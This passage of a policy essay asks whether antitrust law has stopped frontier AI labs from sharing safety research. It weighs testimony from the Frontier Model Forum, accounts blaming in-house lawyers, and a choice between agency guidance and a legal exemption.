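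Agency guidance seems the better first step for sharing safety research, since most such sharing is probably legal already and the agencies can quickly correct a mistake in their guidance. Labs need an exemption or a law mainly for agreements to pause development, which are also the easiest kind of cooperation to abuse.

### Has the law stopped any sharing?

The best evidence is the unusually specific testimony given in June by Chris Meserole, who as director of the Frontier Model Forum would know what its members discuss. In a passage quoted by Just Security, he said that antitrust law had made members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

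The distillation example is weaker evidence about safety research, because labs also want to stop distillation for commercial reasons. Countering it could mean agreeing to refuse the same customers, which might be an illegal boycott, so the lawyers may have been right to be careful.

Just Security also reports that employees of leading labs, speaking off the record, often blame in-house lawyers. Nobody can check these accounts, and antitrust law is a convenient excuse for a company that doesn't want to help a competitor. The essay acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. Its writers aren't neutral, since they had developed an earlier proposal for an exemption and advised the bill's sponsors.

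Labs have written joint papers, tested each other's models and exchanged jailbreaks without an antitrust exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that they have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests.

The labs did not request a meeting with Woodward before mid-September, which makes it harder to believe that the law was their main obstacle. Felstead suggests that labs hadn't sought business-review letters partly because the department might decline to answer, which would leave them more worried about an investigation than before.

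Lawyers were involved in the failed talks between OpenAI and Anthropic about a second round of tests, but no public account blames antitrust law. No regulator or court seems to have publicly stopped AI labs from exchanging safety research. The lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google concerns an alleged slowdown. If antitrust law has prevented useful sharing, it has probably done so when lawyers advised against private conversations, and this leaves no public record.
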